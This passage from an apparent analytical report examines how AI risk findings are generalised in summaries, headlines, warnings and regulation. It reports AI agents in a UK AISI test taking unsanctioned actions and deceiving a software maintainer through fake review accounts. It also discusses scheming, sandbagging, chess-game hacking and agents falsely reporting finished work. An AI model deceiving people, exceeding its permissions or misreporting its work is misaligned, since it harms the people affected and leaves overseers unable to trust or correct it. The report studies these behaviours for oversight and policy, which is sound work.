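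Asking for accuracy made five of the six models tested this way more likely to overgeneralise. Across the study, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, but they did not test this. They also suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which could explain why chatbots overgeneralise even without such a request. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chat websites don't let users change this setting.

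Some of these changes are mild. Readers may hardly notice the difference between "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats and "coffee does not increase" them, though the change counts as an overgeneralisation. But the most frequent change was from a non-generic claim to a generic one, which drops the denominator.

The researchers also compared three of the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with human experts, using 100 full medical articles that *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had summarised. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The chatbots' odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those of the human writers, reported in the paper's abstract as "nearly five times more likely". But odds are not the same as likelihood. If the human writers had generalised in 40% of summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the chatbots at 76%,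 less than twice as likely. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the originals. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and press officers might have generalised more.

These rates may no longer hold, because Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025 and developers have since replaced the models several times. The paper's conclusion that newer models did worse is also weak evidence about future models, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralised less than the older GPT-4 Turbo when given the simple request. The tendency persisted in 2026, when Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 was much more likely than people to choose a generic as the best wording for a result, although they did not ask it to summarise a paper. The tests used scientific and medical texts, so the results may not apply to summaries of system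 cards.

### From 73 summaries to "routinely"

The chatbot study went through the same process when its own university publicised it, in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

| Stage | What readers get | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Results table | LLaMA 3.3 70B, asked for accuracy, broadened 73 of 100 medical abstracts | – |
| Abstract | Three named models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases | Which model and request gave 73%, and that the texts were medical |
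| Press text | Chatbots produce inaccurate conclusions in "up to 73 per cent" of cases | Which three models the range covers, and its lower end |
| Headline | Most leading chatbots "routinely exaggerate" | Every number |

The abstract introduces its range with the words "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but the 26% comes from DeepSeek with the simple request. When the researchers asked for accuracy, the three models ranged from 60% to 73%. Omitting the prompt used for the 26% therefore made the result look better than it was.

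Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary made broader claims than its source, but the press text called the broader summaries "inaccurate". Some of the broader claims may be true, because other studies may support them.

The word "most" in the headline is correct, because six of the ten models produced significantly more generalised conclusions than the originals, and the press text gives that figure further down. "Routinely" is weaker, because it covers a net increase of 21 in 100 as well as one of 73. The press release omits which model the 73% belongs to, so a chatbot that summarises only the release cannot give its user that information.

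### The 122-run test in the news

In its own account of the test, UK AISI gives the counts, names the two models, and explains that the agents had open internet access and the developers' filters were off. It adds that these configurations are not commercially available and that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended.

Three articles appeared on 5 August 2026, the day after the institute published: Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) in *Infosecurity Magazine*, Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026), and Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026). Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* covered the same incident.

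| Text | Who acted | Count | Mentions a test | Mentions open internet and disabled filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's account | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions | Yes | Yes |
| Muncaster's headline | Frontier models | None | Yes | No |
| Abdullahi's headline | Agents | 19 actions | Yes | No |
| Business Standard's headline | Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Yes | No |
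| Alspach's headline | AI agents | None | No | No |

None of the headlines includes a denominator. Even the most specific one identifies the model only as Claude, the name of Anthropic's whole family of models, so a customer who uses a different Claude model could think the headline is about hers.

Headline writers use the present tense for past events, so "Frontier models engage" could mean that some models did this once or that frontier models do it in general. Alspach's headline is hard to read as anything but a claim about AI agents in general.

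The articles still included much of the information missing from their headlines, so what readers learned depended heavily on whether they read on. Muncaster and Business Standard both report the 10 runs out of 122, the internet access and the disabled filters. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) also gives the count and warns that the conditions don't reflect normal public use.

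Journalists did not cause every loss of detail. The sentence Willison quotes from the institute's technical report gives the 19 actions but not the figure of 10 runs, so a reporter who relied on it would have missed the second number. The institute also described the agents' conduct inconsistently. It wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviours", a hedge that Scientific American kept, but it also wrote, without a hedge, that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task" and that such deception had until recently been largely theoretical. Help Net Security's headline, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), closely follows the second passage. Moon's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), goes further than the institute did, because "spree" suggests repeated attacks by both companies' models, whereas 17 of the 19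 actions came from Mythos 5 alone.

By October, simulated scenarios from Järviniemi and colleagues gave better evidence for a claim about more than two models. But the rates varied so widely that "frontier models" still covers systems that behaved very differently.

### The dispute over "scheming"

A year earlier, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the same institute had argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that AI safety research itself generalises too readily. They examine studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want, and compare them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee,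 Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

One of their examples shows how people drop conditions when they retell a story. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be a blind person. *The New York Times* included the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing for the model.

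Summerfield and colleagues also complain that studies lack control conditions. In a well-known study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this might only show that models follow instructions. They also suspect that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour seem sinister. A model that hesitates between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down looks alarming, but the same conflict between instructions would worry nobody if the model were choosing which of two desserts to recommend.

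They also object to wording that implies beliefs and intentions. The paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance. Recognising a test in a transcript is a different skill from knowing that you are being tested. In a chess study, researchers wrote that models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" hack the game. According to Summerfield and colleagues, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%.

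The researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticise had often stated the limits of their work. One study, in which a model hid its insider trading from its manager, described the result as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. An existence proof is enough to support a claim about what models can do. Summerfield and colleagues welcome such caveats, but observe that other people later cite the work as firmer evidence than it is.

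They also answer objections they expect. One is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. They reply that the importance of an outcome should not affect how anyone judges the evidence. That seems right about belief, but it leaves room for precaution, because a government can prepare for something it considers unlikely. Another objection is that a capability is dangerous even if a model has no tendency to use it. They reply that the danger is of a different order, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. They concede that models improve so quickly that a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful. The critics phrased these objections themselves, and the people they criticise might put them more forcefully.

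The 2026 incident met some of the critics' demands. UK AISI published a count and the test conditions along with the story, and nobody had instructed the agent to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues say deception requires an agent to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. The Decoder reports that one of the agent's fake accounts claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and that another thanked it for the review. The agent had submitted the malicious code itself, so the false claim is unlikely to have been an innocent mistake.

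It is less clear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in simulated repeats Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The claim that the agent deceived a maintainer is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it knew it was harming someone, and the phrase "went rogue" does not distinguish between them.

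### When a general statement is justified

Peters and Chin-Yee do not want to abolish generics. They argue that science depends on generalising from samples and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now, beyond the people or systems in one study. Generics also make complex findings easier to understand.

A headline can include the count without being longer. "AI agents targeted outsiders in 10 of 122 UK test runs with filters off" has 14 words and keeps the count and one of the two unusual conditions. Moon's full headline has 17 words and The Decoder's has 18, and neither includes a count. An editor might still prefer the vivid version for commercial reasons, since more people will click on it.

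A general statement is best justified when it describes a mechanism that researchers have seen in many systems. Though cautious, Summerfield and colleagues write that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards desired behaviour, are prone to misalignment when the reward is poorly specified. They cite a large literature on models that exploit such rewards. They give no percentage, but they state when the problem arises, so a developer knows what to fix.

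UK AISI makes a similar but more tentative generalisation, that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Its own test only partly supports this, because faulty prompts account for only some of the runs with unsanctioned actions. A newspaper could print "AI agents are more likely to break rules when a task seems impossible" in little more space than "AI agents break rules", and readers would learn when rule-breaking is more likely.

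## How users respond to developers' warnings

Chatbot users who never open a system card still see a warning from the developer, often a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. That line is true at any error rate above zero, so almost nothing a user sees later could be evidence against it. Researchers have tested this warning and more detailed ones on people judging or using AI systems, so most of the evidence on warnings comes from studies of AI rather than other fields.

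### Risk cards against a one-line disclaimer

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The 116 people in the control group saw only the standard warning that AI can make mistakes at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk of language models, explained it briefly and illustrated it with a flawed answer to a health question. In one example, a user who wants to start a family mentions "my partner", and the chatbot gives advice for "you and your husband".

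The cards came in four versions. Each took its risks from either a general list or one specific to public health, and half also explained causes, for example that a model generates text from probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace. All 500 people then read the same five health conversations and answered questions on five-point scales. In the table, d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation.

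| Measure | Standard line | Risk cards | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in language models for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | −0.45 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26), even though every card used a health example. Explaining the causes may have lowered trust slightly further (d = −0.21), but the main test was not statistically significant.

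Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to raise people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. They conclude that people learned that the system is risky but not what to do about it. But confidence was already close to 4 out of 5, so it had little room to rise, and people can be confident in a bad decision. In the control group, the people who knew least about language models reported the most trust and the most confidence, so losing some confidence may have been an improvement for them.

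### Differences between people and between tasks

The researchers measured AI knowledge with two multiple-choice questions. Their regression results imply that the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong, and by about 0.1 among people who got both right. Confidence about when to use a chatbot fell by about 0.6 points in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in the second. The cards therefore brought the two groups closer together.

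The confidence result is better supported than the trust result. The paper gives the number of these exploratory tests as 15 in one place and 10 in another. With 10 independent tests and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The confidence result (p = 0.001) remains significant after a standard correction for 15 tests. The trust result (p = 0.033) is not significant even after correcting for 10, and neither is a third finding, that the cards reduced confidence most among people who dislike analytical thinking (p = 0.019).

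Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and a search engine for five tasks. The table shows how far the cards moved their preference away from the language model.

| Task | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an impairment or condition | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | 0.441 |
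| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.596 |

Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred the language model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being immediate and non-judgemental, and that warnings about accuracy do not affect this. The comparison may also explain part of the result, because a list of web pages offers little companionship. People might have answered differently if the alternative had been talking to a friend or calling a helpline.

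### What the card readers wrote

After reading the cards, 383 people wrote short reflections. Many already knew that chatbots make mistakes but had not realized how plausible the mistakes look. One wrote, "I did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another had thought some of the example answers were fine until they read about the problem on the card.

Some people drew conclusions that the cards did not support. One took a privacy example to mean that a chatbot was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Others dismissed the examples because they had seen better answers themselves, and one suspected that their $20-a-month subscription explained the difference.

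The most common lesson people took from the warnings was to be careful and check important information, but they rarely wrote what they would check or how. Some thought the risks mainly concerned other users. One person was not personally worried because they were aware of the risks, but they did worry about others.

### Why the cards may have worked

Card readers spent more time thinking about risk than the control group. They had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance, report whether they already knew the information, and write a reflection. The control group did none of this. Some of the fall in trust may therefore have come from the extra attention. Including a group that read equally long cards about a harmless topic would have shown how much. The comparison between health-specific and general cards avoids most of this problem because both groups did the same exercises.

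The cards also combined general claims with examples of failure, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the vaccine study described earlier, individual reports influenced perceived risk more than a statistic did. No card gave a frequency, so the results don't show whether "wrong in 8 of 100 answers" would have lowered trust more or less than the examples did. The researchers measured self-reported trust and confidence after a single exposure, not whether people later used a chatbot more wisely.

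### Less trust, but perhaps as much influence

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how a warning affects people's decisions. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

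The label "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and made it seem less objective (−0.11 for both). They did not significantly change how right people thought they were (−0.08 and −0.09) or how willing they were to repair the relationship (+0.06 and −0.01). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, and may give a false sense of protection.

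The data show only that the warnings did not have a large effect on people's belief in their own rightness. They might still have had a worthwhile one. The warnings changed this belief by 0.08 or 0.09 and perceived objectivity by 0.11, which is almost the same amount, although only the change in objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the 95% intervals for rightness extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment also gives good evidence that the longest warning did not make people meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship.

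One explanation, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings didn't change that feeling. Another is that people accept that a chatbot can sway users but don't think it sways them, as some of the card readers wrote.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people deal with false answers from AI. They separate doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a warning can affect one without affecting the others. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study of three kinds of task, they helped people catch errors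 and rely on the system more appropriately, though few studies have tested this approach.

A general warning is also of limited use to the organisation that issues it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

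### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Specialists in risk communication often recommend telling people how often a harm occurs. Zhou and colleagues argue that this advice doesn't work for general-purpose language models, because people can ask them anything, their answers vary, and nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt will cause harm. They recommend instead telling users where harm is likely to arise.

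A chatbot's overall error rate would depend on the mix of questions, and would change when the users or the model changed. But testers can measure errors on a narrower task. A developer could put 500 questions about drug interactions to one version of a model, have pharmacists mark the answers, and publish the number that were wrong. That figure would help someone asking the model whether two medicines are safe together, though it would be of little use to someone asking for advice on loneliness.

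An error rate doesn't measure how often users are harmed, because some wrong answers do no damage and some users misunderstand correct ones. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, members of the public used language models to work through ten medical scenarios. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual sources. A developer that tested only the model would have overstated its usefulness. The study also shows that researchers can measure how people perform with a model, at least on a defined set of cases.

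### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

Experiments that give users an evaluation number have mostly used simple prediction models, not chatbots. The best-known is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), in which 1,994 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each time, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read no figure. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right in 80% of them.

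The stated accuracy figures were true because the researchers had built four models and tested each on 500 cases. They then chose dates for which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

Before the feedback, people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than the others. Those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who had read no figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards, so its effect shrank by about half. Offering money for correct predictions made no significant difference.

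That is a large change after only 20 cases. If the new dates were typical, combining them with the 500 test cases would have changed the estimate of the model's accuracy only from 90% to 89.6%, or from 60% to 60.8%. Participants could not have calculated this exactly, because they had read only that the earlier test used "a large data set", but they seem to have given their own experience much more weight than 20 cases justified.

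Sometimes experience should outweigh the stated figure. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some learned that the model had been right in only 55% of the first 20 cases. After that, whether they had read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. A model with 90% accuracy would do that badly on 20 typical cases only about 6 times in 100,000, so people who had read 90% had good reason to think that the figure did not apply to their cases. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the accuracy people observed affected their trust whether the stated figure was 50% or 90%, but the stated figure still mattered afterwards.

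If chatbot users behave similarly, a published error rate will matter most before they have much experience with the chatbot. Later, twenty good answers could outweigh the rate, even if it came from a test of thousands of answers. But participants in these experiments received a score after 20 predictions. Chatbot users rarely receive one, and a wrong answer about medicine can look like a right one, so their impression of the chatbot's accuracy may be mistaken.

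### The same accuracy as a percentage and as a count

The closest test of how number formats affect trust in AI is in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. The model was right about 87% of the time, but the study gave some participants lower figures. Even those who read that its accuracy was about 50%, which is no better than guessing between "genuine" and "fake", trusted it more than people who read no figure.

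For another group, the researchers added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Trust fell by about 10%, to a level not significantly different from that of people given no figure. The count seems to have helped people understand what the percentage meant. It also made them worse at the task, because the stated accuracy was false and they trusted the model less than they should have.

It isn't clear that any number raises trust. People in the speed-dating experiment did not follow a "60%" model significantly more than one with no figure. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which reports a later experiment on fake reviews, found that guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly raise trust either. The result for "5 out of 10" is more useful for writing a warning, although it comes from one experiment with a simple model.

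### Confidence scores and safety labels

A system can also show a probability for each answer, so users can judge when to be careful as well as how good the system is overall. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared these probabilities with written explanations on a problem-solving task. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations from a language model. They also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, 75.8% compared with 84.2%.

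Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between probabilities and explanations. If these rates stayed the same regardless of the AI's accuracy, and every recovery led to a right answer, probabilities would be better for an AI that was right less than about 72% of the time, and explanations would be better above that level. A probability is also useful only if it is realistic, and a model that assigns a 95% probability to a wrong answer would mislead its users further.

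Safety labels and certificates carry even less information than a graded word such as "low", because a user may see only that a system has passed. Zhou and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026. In one, labels describing AI products as trustworthy raised trust in the products and people's intention to use them. In the other, certificates raised trust before people had used a system and made them less vigilant. Earlier results are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) lists studies in which labels had no effect on trust, and research on online shops in which seals of approval increased it.

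In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some interviewees worried that technical measurements on labels would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. But without those measurements, users have no way to judge what a label means. Another interviewee wanted a central authority so that companies could not "make up their own label".

### What surveys ask

Surveys of public opinion cannot fill the gap, because many ask people to rate short general statements. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge statements such as "AI raises living standards". *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts judged 71 possible AI developments. Overall, the experts thought the developments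 more likely but less risky than the public did.

One of the survey's statements was "AI considers humans as a threat". Someone who rates this as likely may be thinking of one experimental system or of every chatbot, and the survey can't distinguish the two. In the German data, a statement's perceived risks and benefits predicted almost perfectly how positively people rated it, while its expected likelihood had no significant relation to the rating. This may not mean that frequencies matter little to people, because participants were judging whether something would happen within ten years, not how often a system does it, and nobody gave them a frequency.

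### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested a generic statement about an AI hazard and a reported frequency both separately and together. Such an experiment would need six groups. Three of them would read "AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done", and the other three would not. Within each set of three, one group would read no count, one would read that the agent falsely reported success in 6 of 200 test runs, and one would read that it did so in 60 of 200. Adding neutral text to make all six versions equally long would avoid the main weakness of the card experiment.

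To keep the counts true, the researchers could copy Yin and colleagues by building two agents that have different error rates but do identical work on the experiment's tasks. Participants would use the agent for 20 office tasks. They would earn money for correct work and could open each file to check it, which would take some time. The agent would make several false reports to half of each group and none to the other half.

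Before and after the 20 tasks, participants would estimate a percentage, rate the risk and say whether the generic statement is true. The researchers would also record how often people check the files. The observed-case model described earlier makes precise predictions for the percentages. These figures assume that every prevalence seems equally likely at the start and that a generic is worth three cases:

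| What participants read | Estimate before the tasks | Estimate after 20 tasks with no false report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 4.5% |
| Generic only | 80% | 16% |
| 6 of 200 | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Generic and 6 of 200 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 60 of 200 | 30.2% | 27.5% |
| Generic and 60 of 200 | 31.2% | 28.4% |

Real participants would probably start well below 50%, but the pattern matters more than the exact values. In this model, a generic statement has a large effect alone but almost none beside a count. Experience should also outweigh the generic statement much sooner than it outweighs the count, because the statement carries the weight of only three cases and the count carries the weight of 200.

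If people hold generic and statistical beliefs separately, the percentages could follow this pattern while behaviour did not. People who had read the generic statement would still call it true after 20 clean tasks, and would keep checking more files than people who had read only the count. If only the presence of a number matters, "6 of 200" and "60 of 200" would produce similar risk ratings.

The experiment would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. Testing whether a count changes the effect of a generic means comparing two such differences, which takes about twice as many people per group, or 8,400 in total. Participants' basic pay would come to about $25,000, assuming 15 minutes each at the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid.

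## How regulators and outside reviewers read developers' risk reports

Officials and auditors see more of a developer's evidence than chatbot users do, and some of them can ask for the rest. The rules that give them this access mostly let the developer choose how to word the risk. The European Union's code of practice and state laws in California and Illinois do not require developers to assign a probability to a catastrophe. New York has aligned its law with California's.

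| Rules | Form of the risk claim | Who receives it | Who can question it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Numbers, grades or both, with the test results | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries in the developer's own words | The public; a state emergency office for risks from internal use | The Attorney General, in court |
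| New York's RAISE Act | A published transparency report | The public; the Department of Financial Services for incidents | The Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Summaries, as in California | The public and two state bodies | An independent auditor from 2028, and the Attorney General |

The state laws cover *frontier models*, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

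### Europe leaves the wording open but asks for the evidence

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can choose to meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that signs the code sends a Model Report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. National security law is the only accepted reason for redacting the report.

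For each large-scale risk, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can give a single grade, such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a range of percentages beside a range of costs in euros. The code attaches no percentages to "unlikely", so two developers could use the word for very different probabilities and both comply.

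The code is stricter about the limits that a developer sets for itself. The developer must divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above the model's current level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. This makes it harder to relax the limit just before a release. A developer can still revise its tiers if it records how and why.

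The developer must also include in the Model Report every test result that matters for understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must compare how risky the model is with safeguards in place and when testers draw out everything the model can do, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. An official who reads that a risk is "low" can therefore also see what would lead the developer to change that rating, which a general assurance of safety leaves out.

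Each test result comes with at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did. Five samples help an official see what the testers counted, but they are a poor check on how often it happened. If a developer had run the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which 10 of 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, five random runs would include at least one such run only about 35% of the time. An official would need 31 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also supply any run that shaped its view of a risk.

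The public sees much less than officials do. A developer publishes a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A journalist could therefore see the same grade as an official but much less of the evidence behind it.

The AI Office also needs enough people to read the reports. In a July 2025 statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended a safety unit of 100 staff. They expected 5 to 15 developers to fall under these rules. Staffing may have changed since then.

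### California asks for an explanation

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows the developer to include this information in a system card. California officials therefore mostly read the same document as everyone else. But the developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, usually every three months, and these are exempt from the state's public records law.

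In the same law, the Legislature declares that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks, so two developers can describe the same risk in ways that nobody can compare.

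The law's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on the word "material", which is a matter of degree, and the law gives no percentage for it. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer that estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000 could honestly decide that the risk is too small to count, and an official could disagree.

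The committee's analysis is one of the few documents that show how officials restate such a claim. Its opening summary describes catastrophic risks as those "that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This omits serious injuries and the fact that the model only has to contribute to the harm. The full definition begins on the next page, but a legislator who read only the summary would have thought the law was narrower than it is. Journalists left out similar details when they wrote headlines about the UK institute's test.

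### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, adds that an office within the department will administer the act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The department might use this power to require a common scale or a standard table of results, but that is a guess.

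From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check what they report about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. California's legislators also considered requiring an audit, starting in 2030, but dropped it to meet opponents' concerns.

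The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier official text of the bill, lets the auditor see unredacted documents. It bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer from making payment depend on the result. It also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify their claims more easily. That format would help with numbers, but using software to collect every developer's "low" wouldn't show whether they all meant the same thing by it.

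The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, which is different from judging whether a risk grade is right. Suppose a developer's published procedure is to run a sabotage test 20 times and call the risk "low" if no sabotage occurs. If the developer does this and sees no sabotage, an auditor could find that it followed its procedure perfectly, even though zero cases in 20 independent runs is compatible with a sabotage rate of almost 14%. Levi and colleagues note that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a good one might point out the weakness. State officials then receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

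### When a graded word could break the law

California and Illinois both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's law and the earlier Illinois text exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California. In Illinois they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

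A numerical claim is easier to prove false than a verbal one. If a developer claims that its model evades controls in under 0.01% of outputs and its own logs show 0.5%, the Attorney General has a simple case. If the developer had written "rarely", she would first have to establish what "rarely" meant. The rule may therefore encourage cautious lawyers to prefer words to numbers, although nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

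California's Attorney General could argue that a true statement was misleading. For example, a developer might report a rate of 0.01% from ordinary use and leave out a rate of 20% from a test of the same behaviour under pressure. The published figure would be accurate, but readers would probably draw a different conclusion if they saw both. Evidence of what the developer believed would also support her argument. California's law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to her, and she might learn from them that staff had described a risk in harsher terms than the developer published.

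Developers in California can also face a penalty for failing to follow their own published safety framework. This makes some risk grades easier to enforce than others. An official can check whether a developer has the safeguards its framework requires for a model at the "Critical" level, but has no similar way to check a "low" grade if it has no agreed consequence.

### Incident reports without denominators

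Officials also receive reports of individual incidents. In California a developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, and in New York and Illinois it has 72 hours. On its form, California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. California doesn't ask how often the model did similar work without trouble.

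From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will give legislators an annual report with combined data on AI safety incidents. Suppose it lists 12 incidents one year and 24 the next. If customers gave developers' agents four times as many tasks in the second year, the rate of incidents per task has halved, but a legislator who sees only the totals will probably conclude that AI has become more dangerous.

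The definition also excludes many events that made news in 2026. To count as an incident, an event must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the UK institute's test, an agent deceived an outside software maintainer, and the institute found no resulting harm. A developer that had run the same test probably would not have had to report it in California.

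The EU code is broader. It requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, within five days. Later reports must cover the causes and any relevant pattern of near misses. A developer may also have to revise its Model Report after a near miss.

### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

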